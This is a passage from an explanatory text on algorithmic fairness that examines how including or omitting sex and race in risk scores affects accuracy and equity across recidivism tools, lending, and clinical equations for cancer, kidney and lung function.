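With sex as an input, the tool would stop flagging the women in the band and would classify 63% of them correctly, while its predictions for the men would not change. The accuracy gap would go from 15 points in men's favour to 11 points in women's. The tool would also miss every woman in the band who is arrested again, so the false negative gap would grow from zero to 100 points.

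Skeem and colleagues recommend interpreting the same score differently for each sex. This uses sex in the decision but not in the score, as separate thresholds do. They caution that few researchers had tested other instruments for this bias, and that tools including sex might also overpredict.

Later evidence from juvenile justice strengthened the case for including sex. In *Comparing meters to yards*, Hamilton, Kobie and Kigerl compared ways of building a risk tool on data from 241,596 young people in ten states. Gender-neutral methods were likely to place girls in a higher risk category than was justified. Including more girls in the training data or weighting the sexes equally had similar problems, because both methods still produce one rule for both sexes. Using separate methods for each sex removed the error.

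### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS, the commercial tool used in the Broward County data, is harder to assess because its owner keeps the formula secret. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that most of the tool's errors about women were high scores, while most of its errors about men were low scores. If the scores were calibrated by sex, men and women with the same score would reoffend at the same rate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes COMPAS as calibrated by gender but also cites a finding that it places too many women in high-risk groups, so the evidence on calibration is not settled.

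The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS's use of sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had mentioned Loomis's COMPAS result when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that relying on the score in sentencing denies a defendant due process because the score depends partly on gender. He said COMPAS treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said all offenders answered the same questions and each was then compared with others of the same sex.

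Both sides accepted that men reoffend more on average. Loomis replied that an accurate generalisation can still be unconstitutional, and cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. However, the Court decided that case on equal protection grounds, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

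The court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, and that including gender, if it "promotes accuracy", serves defendants as well as institutions. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

The court's first point matches the PCRA arithmetic, where the shared score was wrong for both sexes in opposite directions. Its second point is weaker because leaving out sex makes scores too low for men. A more accurate score would have raised the predicted risk of a man like Loomis. The opinion also includes no measurement of how much gender improves COMPAS. The court requires any report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

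Corbett-Davies and Goel use the example of Wisconsin's gender-specific tools to argue more broadly that a score can be fair to women only if it reflects that women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar histories.

### What sets the direction of the error

An unaware score can be wrong in either direction. Take people who share the same recorded inputs x, and let m(x) be the share of them who are men. Let p(x, men) and p(x, women) be the true chances of the outcome. As in the earlier loan examples, the best unaware score is their weighted average:

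unaware score = m(x) × p(x, men) + (1 − m(x)) × p(x, women)

Subtracting p(x, women) gives the error for women:

error for women = m(x) × [p(x, men) − p(x, women)]

The sign of the bracketed term determines the direction of the error. The score is too high for women if men with the same inputs have a higher chance of the outcome, and too low if men have a lower chance. The share m(x) scales the error, so the smaller group at any x has the larger error. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

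Leaving out the attribute also distorts the weights on the inputs that remain. For a straight-line model,

weight on x without the attribute = β + γδ

where β is the weight x would have if the model included the attribute, γ is the attribute's own weight, and δ is the change in the group's share of the population for each unit of x. Suppose that in the loan example the share of women falls by 10 points with each extra year of experience. The weight on experience then drops from 2 points a year to 2 + 4 × (−0.1) = 1.6, because experience is now partly a sign of being a man, and men repay less often. The model underrates experience as well as women.

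A difference in base rates does not by itself create omitted-variable bias. In a study by Skeem and Lowenkamp of more than 34,000 offenders, summarized by Palo Alto University, Black offenders had modestly higher PCRA scores than White offenders, mostly because they had longer criminal histories. But at a given score, the two groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. Criminal history already accounted for the difference, so adding race would have changed little.

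The direction of the error from leaving out sex also depends on the outcome the model predicts. In the AMS equation, women were less likely to find work than men with the same record, so a model without gender would have overestimated their chances.

### Black borrowers and a reversed sign

One lender's data can contain errors in both directions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced every loan without using race or gender. The researchers had all of the software's inputs but not its risk score, so they trained a substitute model on those inputs. They compared it with a version that also used race and gender, which the platform had estimated from borrowers' names.

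| | Black borrowers | White borrowers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who defaulted | 13.4% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Score without race and gender | too low | about right | slightly too high | about right |
| Predicted change in approvals if the score used race and gender (points) | −3 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

As in the Kelley study, leaving out gender made women look riskier than they were. But Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same recorded inputs, so leaving out race made them look safer. Coots and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation may be that credit files don't record money that friends and family can lend in a crisis, though they say the true cause is hard to pin down.

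The researchers also checked the result using profit, because default rates share a weakness with positive predictive values: both average over safe and risky borrowers. In a competitive market, a lender that judges risk correctly should earn about the same return from every group, because it charges riskier borrowers more. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

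Two other explanations for the gaps found little support. The platform deliberately sought higher returns from riskier borrowers, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable. The researchers also tested whether the gaps arose because some groups were better at shopping around. They simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, and the gaps remained.

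With race and gender included, the substitute score was calibrated for every group, but it ranked borrowers barely better, with AUROC rising from 0.665 to 0.667. Most applicants' scores presumably moved little, and a developer looking at overall performance would have seen almost no reason to add the attributes. The average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The researchers present these changes only as an illustration, because US lending law forbids such a model.

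The audit relies on the platform's estimates of race and gender. Errors in those estimates put some borrowers in the wrong group, which probably makes the measured gaps smaller than the real ones. Coots and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of other lending data that found gaps in the same direction. One found that consumer credit scores underestimate the risk of Black borrowers, and the other found that they overestimate the risk of women with poor credit.

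Leaving out an attribute can also cause errors against one group and in favour of another in the same decision. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a diabetes score that leaves out race and ethnicity. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test they could expect to benefit from, while about 9% of white patients would receive one that was not worth its cost.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

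The case for adding an attribute depends on the recorded outcome being the right one. A lender's books show who repaid, which is close to what the lender cares about. Recidivism studies mostly count arrests, but police miss some crimes and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The resulting label bias can reverse the effect of adding an input that looks useful.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record where there are more police. They are therefore less likely to commit another crime but may still be more likely to be arrested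 again, and a model trained on arrests learns only their risk of arrest.

The paper turns this into a small mathematical model. Every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each of two periods,

arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × offending + chance

A person's offending in the first period has a correlation of 0.4 with their offending in the second, and policing does not affect it. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and the other also uses the level of policing where the person lives. Solving the equations that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give in their supplement yields these errors, measured as the root mean squared error, where lower is better:

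| Inputs | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.914 | 1.068 |

The added input improves the model's predictions of the outcome a developer can check but worsens its predictions of offending, the outcome that matters. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1, and the larger model's error on offending is higher than that.

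The same equations show what happens to two people whose past arrests are one standard deviation above average, when policing is one standard deviation above average in one person's area and one below average in the other's.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Score from past arrests | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Score from past arrests and policing | +0.45 | −0.29 |
| Expected future offending | +0.11 | +0.27 |

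The larger model ranks them in the wrong order.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an extra input can make a model trained on the recorded outcome worse at predicting the true outcome. This happens when, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. It also happens when the extra input has no relation to the true outcome among these people. The proof assumes that the model is linear in the extra input and measures performance by squared error.

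Their underlying formula for adding an input is

change in squared error on the true outcome = (fall in squared error on the recorded outcome) − 2C

where C is the covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same other inputs, averaged over all such groups. In the example, the squared error on arrests falls by 0.115. C is −0.024, so the squared error on offending rises by 0.115 + 0.047, or about 0.162. An input that greatly improves predictions of the recorded outcome therefore does more damage, unless the new predictions also follow the truth.

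For linear models, the formula implies that adding an input helps only if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is more than half as strongly related to the true outcome as to the recorded one. In the example, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. If the recorded outcome differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, adding inputs cannot hurt the model in this way.

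The PCRA study counted arrests, and police may be more willing to arrest men than women for the same conduct. Even so, including sex should improve predictions of crime if real differences in offending account for at least half of the 15-point gap between men and women with moderate scores. The wider gap for violent crime makes this more plausible. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers believe arrests for violence are less affected by label bias than arrests for minor offences.

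Race is a harder case than sex. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study in which police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did the same. Black and white offenders with the same PCRA score are arrested at equal rates, but if police generally arrest Black offenders more readily, the Black offenders would be committing fewer crimes. The score would then overstate their offending even though it is calibrated for arrests.

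The researchers then analyzed 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their smaller model predicted future arrests from age and past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who went on to offend, they simulated offending many times, varying how strongly the district was related to crime among people of the same age and arrest record. The smaller model predicted the simulated crimes better when that relationship was negative, and the larger one did better when it was clearly positive. The researchers cannot determine the true relationship from these cases, so a developer would need other evidence about it before deciding whether to add the district.

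### Health costs as a stand-in for health

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found label bias in a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for future illness, but unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

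Leaving out race did not prevent the bias, and including it would probably have made it worse. At the same level of illness, Black patients have lower costs on average, so a model that used race to predict costs more accurately would tend to lower their scores further. Obermeyer and colleagues instead recommended having the model predict a more direct measure of health.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data from that study to test what a developer can do if costs are the only outcome available. They trained two models to predict costs. One had 150 inputs, including race, sex, age, past costs and current health, and the other had only the 128 inputs on current health. They counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients, whatever the size of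 the programme.

The smaller model dropped past costs and all of the demographic inputs, so the test does not isolate the effect of leaving out race. Dropping past costs may account for most of the improvement, since they carry the effects of unequal access directly into the prediction. The public data are also a synthetic version of the original records, altered to protect patients' privacy.

A developer who suspects label bias can collect the true outcome for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model on, it can show whether an input improves predictions of the true outcome. The developer can also model the errors in the record, for instance by using public health surveys to estimate how many people in each group have undiagnosed diabetes. This requires a trustworthy outside estimate, and such estimates are scarce for crime because unreported offences leave no administrative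 record.

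## Race in clinical risk scores: uneven data quality

Adding an input can make a model worse when the recorded outcome is faulty, as with arrests or medical costs. When the inputs are faulty, adding group membership often improves the model. If clinics record a fact less reliably for one group, a model without group membership gives that fact the same weight for everyone, and adding group membership can correct the error.

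Race is the most disputed example. Adding it to a colorectal cancer score put more Black patients in the high-risk group. Removing it from the standard equation for kidney function widened the gap in average error between Black and other patients. Removing it from lung function tests barely affects how well they predict illness, but changes the diagnoses of millions of people.

### Family history that never reached the record

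People whose close relatives had colorectal cancer are more likely to develop it, so doctors ask about family history. A "no" in the record can mean that no relative had the disease, but also that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) uses data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the White participants developed the disease. Yet a smaller share of Black participants reported an affected relative (5.9%, against 8.4% of White participants), and a larger share answered "don't know" (7.2%, against 4.4%).

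A reported history was also less informative for Black participants. Among White participants, the odds of cancer were 1.74 times as high for those who reported a history as for those who did not. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported history barely helped predict who would develop cancer.

Zink and colleagues then compared two logistic regressions. The unaware model used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The aware model added race and let family history have a different weight for Black participants. The table shows the odds of cancer under each model, relative to those of a White participant with no reported family history, all else being equal.

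| | Unaware: no reported history | Unaware: reported history | Aware: no reported history | Aware: reported history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The unaware model used the same weight on family history for both groups, a compromise that suited neither. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the aware model was better calibrated for both. The aware model was only slightly better at ranking people by risk, with an AUROC of 0.613 compared with 0.606 for the unaware model.

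The effect on who counts as high-risk was larger. The Black share of the highest-scoring half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The unaware model therefore placed about 48% of Black and 55% of White participants in the top half, while the aware model placed about 54% and 41% there. The selection gap changed direction and grew from about 7 points to 12.

Under-reporting probably explains only part of this. If only half of the Black participants with an affected relative reported it, about 6% of those with no reported history would have one, which would raise that group's risk only slightly. A true ratio of 1.74 would then look like about 1.66, not 0.98. Other errors, such as participants naming the wrong type of cancer, could weaken the link further, and chance may also contribute because the two estimates are imprecise. Zink and colleagues found that the difference persisted when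 they coded family history in other ways and when they added education, income and insurance. They attribute the higher risk of Black participants without a reported history to several causes, including access to care and environment.

The correction works whatever the cause, because the race-aware model estimates from the data how strongly a reported family history predicts risk in each group. Similarly, in *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a selection procedure kept family history in the model for European Americans but dropped it from the model for African Americans.

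Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied the same problem in public services. American agencies can see the medical claims of people on public insurance but not those of the privately insured. A record of zero mental health treatments can therefore mean that a person had no treatment or that the agency has no data on it. A model that uses such records to predict the risk of child neglect, for example, can give poorer families higher risk scores than richer ones with the same history.

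Akpinar and colleagues show that under-reporting pulls the weight on the affected input towards zero. In theory, under-reporting can narrow the selection gap, but in their experiments on real data it usually widened the gap. Correcting the weights alone did not reliably help. Even a model with the true weights could produce less equal results than one fitted to the faulty data, because it still received faulty records when it made predictions.

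### Equal noise, unequal errors

An input can produce unequal errors across groups even if it is equally noisy for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for linear regression with unlimited data, correct outcomes and the same true relationship in both groups, where the only flaw was random noise added to each input.

Take a test that measures ability. Each observed score x is the person's true ability z plus noise that averages zero. Suppose that true ability has a mean of m and a variance of V in some group, and that the noise has a variance of N. A linear prediction of ability starts from the mean and moves some fraction k of the way towards the observed score:

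prediction = m + k(x − m)

The average squared error of this prediction is

(1 − k)²V + k²N

The first term is the cost of moving too little towards the score, and the second is the cost of following the noise. The error is smallest when

k = V / (V + N)

If the test is perfect, N is zero and the prediction equals the score. The noisier the test, the closer the best prediction is to the group's average.

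Suppose group A has a mean of 60 and group B a mean of 50, and V and N are both 100 in each group, so k is one half. For someone who scores 80, an aware model predicts 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70 if they are in A and 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 if they are in B. The prediction is lower in B because 80 is further above that group's mean, so chance probably contributed more to the score.

An unaware model has to use one line for both groups. If the groups are the same size, the overall mean is 55 and the variance of true ability is 125, which is the 100 within each group plus 25 from the difference between their means. The best prediction is then 125/225, or about 0.56, of the way from the overall mean to the person's score, so everyone who scores 80 gets a prediction of about 69.

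This line is wrong on average for both groups. Members of B score 50 on average, and the model predicts 55 − 0.56 × 5, or about 52.2, so it overpredicts their ability by 2.2 points. It underpredicts A by the same amount. In general,

difference between the groups' average errors = (difference in means) × N / (total variance of true ability + N)

which is 4.4 points here. Adding the group removes this difference, because each group then has its own starting point.

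In this example, the effect of adding group membership on the accuracy gap depends on the groups' relative sizes. When the groups are equal in size, it lowers the average squared error from about 55.6 to 50 in both, so predictions improve for both but there is no gap to close. If A makes up 80% of the population, the unaware model's line lies closer to the best line for A, and its average squared error is about 51 for A and 64 for B. Adding group membership reduces both to 50 and closes the gap. If ability varied more widely in one group than in the other, some of the gap would remain.

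The aware model also gives different predictions to equally able people. If two people, one from each group, both have a true ability of 70, then on average the aware model predicts 65 for the one from group A and 60 for the one from group B, while the unaware model predicts the same for both. Khani and Liang show that the aware model relies more on group membership as noise increases.

On the Stanford AI Lab blog, Khani illustrates this with a hiring example. If an employer wants people with a predicted ability of at least 65, an unaware model requires a score of 73 from everyone, while an aware model requires 70 from members of A and 80 from members of B, the group with the lower average. In medicine, the same arithmetic often favours the group that is worse off, because a higher predicted risk can bring a patient more care.

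The group's weight also depends on the gap between the groups in the training data. Suppose B's mean rises to 60, so that the two groups are alike. The unaware model immediately has the same average error for both. The aware model keeps predicting 5 points less for members of B until developers retrain it on newer data. Even then, the difference shrinks only as the new records outnumber the old.

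Khani and Liang added noise to real records to test whether the pattern held when their assumptions were not met. In data on law students, 86% of whom were white, noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups only when the model was not given race. Noise did not change the gap between male and female students, who had similar averages.

### Recurrence after cancer surgery

In the colorectal screening score, the aware model was better for both groups by most reported measures. For a related score, the results depended more on the measure. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, predicted whether cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients of a Californian health system. Such a score can help decide who gets intensive follow-up. Cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients,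 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

The researchers compared a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. They flagged anyone with a predicted recurrence risk above 5%. The cut-off is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test.

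| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| False negative rate, unaware | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, unaware | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, unaware | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
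| Net benefit, aware | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Adding race raised the scores of the three minority groups and lowered those of White patients. As a result, the model missed fewer recurrences in the minority groups but gave more false alarms, with the opposite changes among White patients. The widest false negative gap between any two groups narrowed from 8.9 points to 7.6, and the widest false positive gap grew from 5.6 points to 17.8.

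Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. The calibration results support this conclusion most clearly. For Black patients, the model without race overestimated risk at the low end and underestimated it at the high end, and adding race largely corrected this. The evidence on false negatives is weak because only about 61 patients in the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group had a recurrence, so the drop in their false negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people. The wider gap in false positives is a much firmer result because it is based on thousands of patients.

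Plain accuracy also shifted in favor of White patients. The published rates imply that the unaware model classified roughly 37% of White patients and 43% of Black patients correctly, while the aware model classified 41% and 35% correctly. Accuracy is low in both models because the cut-off flags most patients. Accuracy also treats a missed recurrence and a needless test as equally bad, so the researchers calculated net benefit as well. A 5% cut-off implies that catching one recurrence is worth 19 unnecessary follow-ups. Net benefit therefore counts the recurrences caught, subtracts one for every 19 false alarms, and expresses the result as a share of the best possible total.

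Net benefit here counts one detected recurrence as equal to 19 false alarms. Among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the aware model detected about five more recurrences and raised about 75 more false alarms, so net benefit rose. For Black patients, it detected about one more recurrence but raised about 47 more false alarms, so net benefit fell. Net benefit also fell for White patients, because the model missed about ten more recurrences and avoided only about 100 false alarms. Over all patients, it fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.6%. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone intensively had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than that of either model.

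Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. This almost closed the false negative gap, but it widened the false positive gap to 24 points and ranked patients less well in every group. They blame small subgroups, the same problem that limited separate models for sex and age.

### Kidney function: an error that removal cannot shrink

The dispute over race in kidney tests is easier to settle with data because doctors can measure kidney function directly. The usual measure is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres adjusted for body size. To measure it, doctors give the patient a marker substance and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. Laboratories instead estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black Americans have higher average creatinine than other Americans with the same measured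 GFR, so the equation most laboratories used from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with direct measurements of GFR in 4,050 people, 14% of them Black. The table gives the median error of the creatinine equations.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
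|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Same equation, race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Deleting the multiplier gives Black patients the same estimates as other patients and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Refitting the equation spreads the error over both groups without changing the difference between them. Inker and colleagues checked this by varying the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, which moved error from one group to the other but left the difference the same. The same weighted averaging made loan scores wrong for women.

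The 2009 equation was also inaccurate. It overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which can delay diagnosis and treatment. If a clinic refers patients for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20, a Black patient whose estimate would be 20 without the multiplier would get about 23 with it and have to wait. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences between methods of measuring GFR, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate for Black participants and too low for the others, but the difference in error between the groups remained.

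In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the eGFR equation. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the national transplant network required the refitted equation for transplant candidates from 27 July 2022. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* reports that KDIGO, the international body that writes kidney guidelines, also advises against using race.

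The effect on patients depends on which replacement a laboratory adopts. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* projects that deleting the multiplier would raise the share of Black adults classified as having kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people. The refitted equation raises that share less, but it also reduces the number of other people with a diagnosis. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis. In *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of the patients studied no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 equation.

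A lower estimate brings earlier treatment and access to transplants, but it can also rule out drugs that damaged kidneys cannot clear. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation on 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Deleting the multiplier raised the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. By contrast, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a study of 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic, found that the refitted equation had little effect on dosing. The two results are compatible because deletion lowers Black patients' estimates more than refitting does (about 11 points versus 7 in the Inker data), and because drugs have different cut-offs.

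Results from the United States may not carry over to other countries. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* covers 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation lowered estimates of kidney function for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and modestly raised the share of them classified as having kidney disease, but almost everyone in the study stayed in the same category.

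A better measurement can remove most of the dilemma. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, and an equation based on it needs no race term. Inker and colleagues found that a refitted equation using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than one using either alone, with smaller differences between Black and other participants. Hsu and colleagues also found that cystatin C made race unnecessary, in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021). But they disagreed with Inker and colleagues about creatinine, according to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*. They concluded that leaving race out of creatinine equations systematically misclassifies patients, even after adjusting for other influences on creatinine.

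### Lung function: the definition of normal

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out, in total and in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and the older equations also used race. American testing machines lowered the expected value by 10% to 15% for Black patients and by 4% to 6% for Asian patients, according to *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*.

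Suppose the expected volume is 3.0 litres for a White patient and 2.6 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and each blows out 2.2 litres. That is 73% of the expected volume for the White patient and 85% for the Black patient. Doctors usually treat 80% or more as normal, so only the White patient appears to have a problem.

The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023. These are roughly an average across racial groups, so Black patients' lung function is now rated worse and White patients' better. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the new equations raised the rated severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 0.3%. For White patients, they lowered it for 19.3% and raised it for 0.2%.

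Projections from national survey data suggest that the switch to race-neutral lung-function equations could reclassify breathing impairment for 12.5 million Americans. Annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. About 750,000 Black adults could become ineligible for work as firefighters, and about 1.3 million White adults could become eligible. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient, which could spare some patients complications and deny others a cure.

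Researchers can check a kidney equation against measured GFR, but no measurement establishes what a person's normal lung volume should be. The old lung equations estimated it from people who seemed healthy. If Black people in that sample were more likely to have breathed polluted air as children, the race adjustment would treat the resulting damage as normal. This resembles label bias, because the reference values would include the damage that the test is meant to detect.

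Researchers can still compare how well the two versions predict symptoms, hospital visits and death, and they perform almost identically. For each outcome, the probability of correctly ranking two people differs by at most about one percentage point. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* reports that the race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans. As with the Swiss job-seeker models, the choice between versions with nearly equal predictive performance greatly affected who would be selected.

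Hospitals are still switching to race-neutral lung function equations. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that the system's own hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco, recently did so. It also describes a 2025 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Khazanchi and colleagues that calls for remedies for people whose disability ratings or workers' compensation may have been too low because of the old equations.

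### The objection to race correction

Beyond errors in particular equations, critics worry that race adjustments can move Black patients into lower-risk categories and so reduce their access to screening and preventive care. Zink and colleagues cite the best-known critique, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020), for this concern. They also accept that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences.

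Race is a crude category for either purpose. Dividing patients into Black and non-Black ignores differences in ancestry within each group and doesn't capture an individual's income, neighbourhood or access to care. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which covers the health service for American veterans, calls the race terms in lung tests poor proxies for structural racism and the other causes of reduced lung function.

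If race is only a proxy for social conditions, measuring those conditions should make race unnecessary. Khor and colleagues point to some scores in which researchers replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy in any group. But adding education, income and insurance to the colorectal screening score did not remove the difference between Black and White participants. Either race was a proxy for something nobody had recorded, or the recorded measures were too crude.

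Coots, Goel and co-authors reply to the critics that the test of a race adjustment is whether it changes decisions for the better. This shifts attention from the average error to the patients whose treatment would change. Suppose that follow-up is worth its burden for anyone with a risk above 5%. At exactly 5%, benefit and burden balance, and the value of a correct decision grows with the patient's distance from that point:

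gain from a correct decision = |true risk − 5%| × (benefit to a patient who needs follow-up + burden on a patient who does not)

If a race adjustment correctly moves a patient's estimated risk from 4.5% to 5.5%, across the cut-off for extra follow-up, the patient gains only a little from that follow-up. A patient with a true risk of 15% gains twenty times as much, but a score that omits race would very likely have flagged that patient already. A badly calibrated score can therefore do little harm if most of its errors leave patients on the correct side of the cut-off. This helps to explain why adding race to the recurrence model improved calibration for Black patients without improving their net benefit.

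The results of the test differ between scores. In the colorectal screening model, including race moved Black participants towards more screening, the reverse of what the critics feared. Similarly, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that a model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who developed advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did. The old kidney equation fits the critics' description much better, because its multiplier kept some Black patients off transplant lists. In the lung tests, including race changed many decisions, with almost no gain in prediction to justify the changes.

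The test also leaves out some drawbacks of using race. A patient may object to a doctor who reads the same blood result differently because of race, even if the reading is more accurate on average. Khor and colleagues describe a conflict between giving the same care to patients with the same clinical record and giving more care to a disadvantaged group so that it becomes equally healthy. The first idea of fairness favours an unaware model, while the second can favour an aware one. The ability test involved a similar choice between equal average errors and equal treatment of equally able people.

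Better data reduce the harm from either choice. If each person in the example sits the test twice and the model uses the average, the variance of the noise falls from 100 to 50. The gap between the aware model's predictions for equally able members of A and B then shrinks from 5 points to 3.3, and the unaware model's average error in each group from 2.2 points to 1.4. Khani and Liang recommend repeated measurement for this reason. Collecting more records that are equally noisy would not reduce either figure.

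## Using the attribute in training but not at prediction

Using race in a clinical score can make results more equal across groups, but patients of different races with otherwise identical records then get different scores. Using the attribute only in training is meant to avoid this conflict. The attribute guides the fitting, usually towards equal results, but the finished model does not take it as an input. People with the same other inputs then get the same prediction, whatever their group. The model can also be used where the law forbids the attribute as an input, or where nobody has recorded it.

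Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that withholding the attribute at prediction often makes treatment equal only formally. In their experiments, models that used gender in training but not at prediction closed the selection gap by favouring people whose other inputs were typical of women. This helped some men, while some well-qualified women lost their places.

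### Penalties and altered labels

A fairness penalty adds a second term to the loss that training minimises. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, use one that aims for equal selection:

total loss = loss from mistakes + λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²

If men's scores average 0.60 and women's average 0.40, the squared difference is 0.04, and with λ = 2 the gap adds 0.08 to the loss. Training then raises women's scores and lowers men's until narrowing the gap further would increase the loss from mistakes by more than it reduces the penalty. A larger λ gives a narrower gap and usually a less accurate model. Other methods use a constraint, a limit the gap may not exceed. Both approaches use the group column only to measure the gap during training, so the developer can discard it afterwards.

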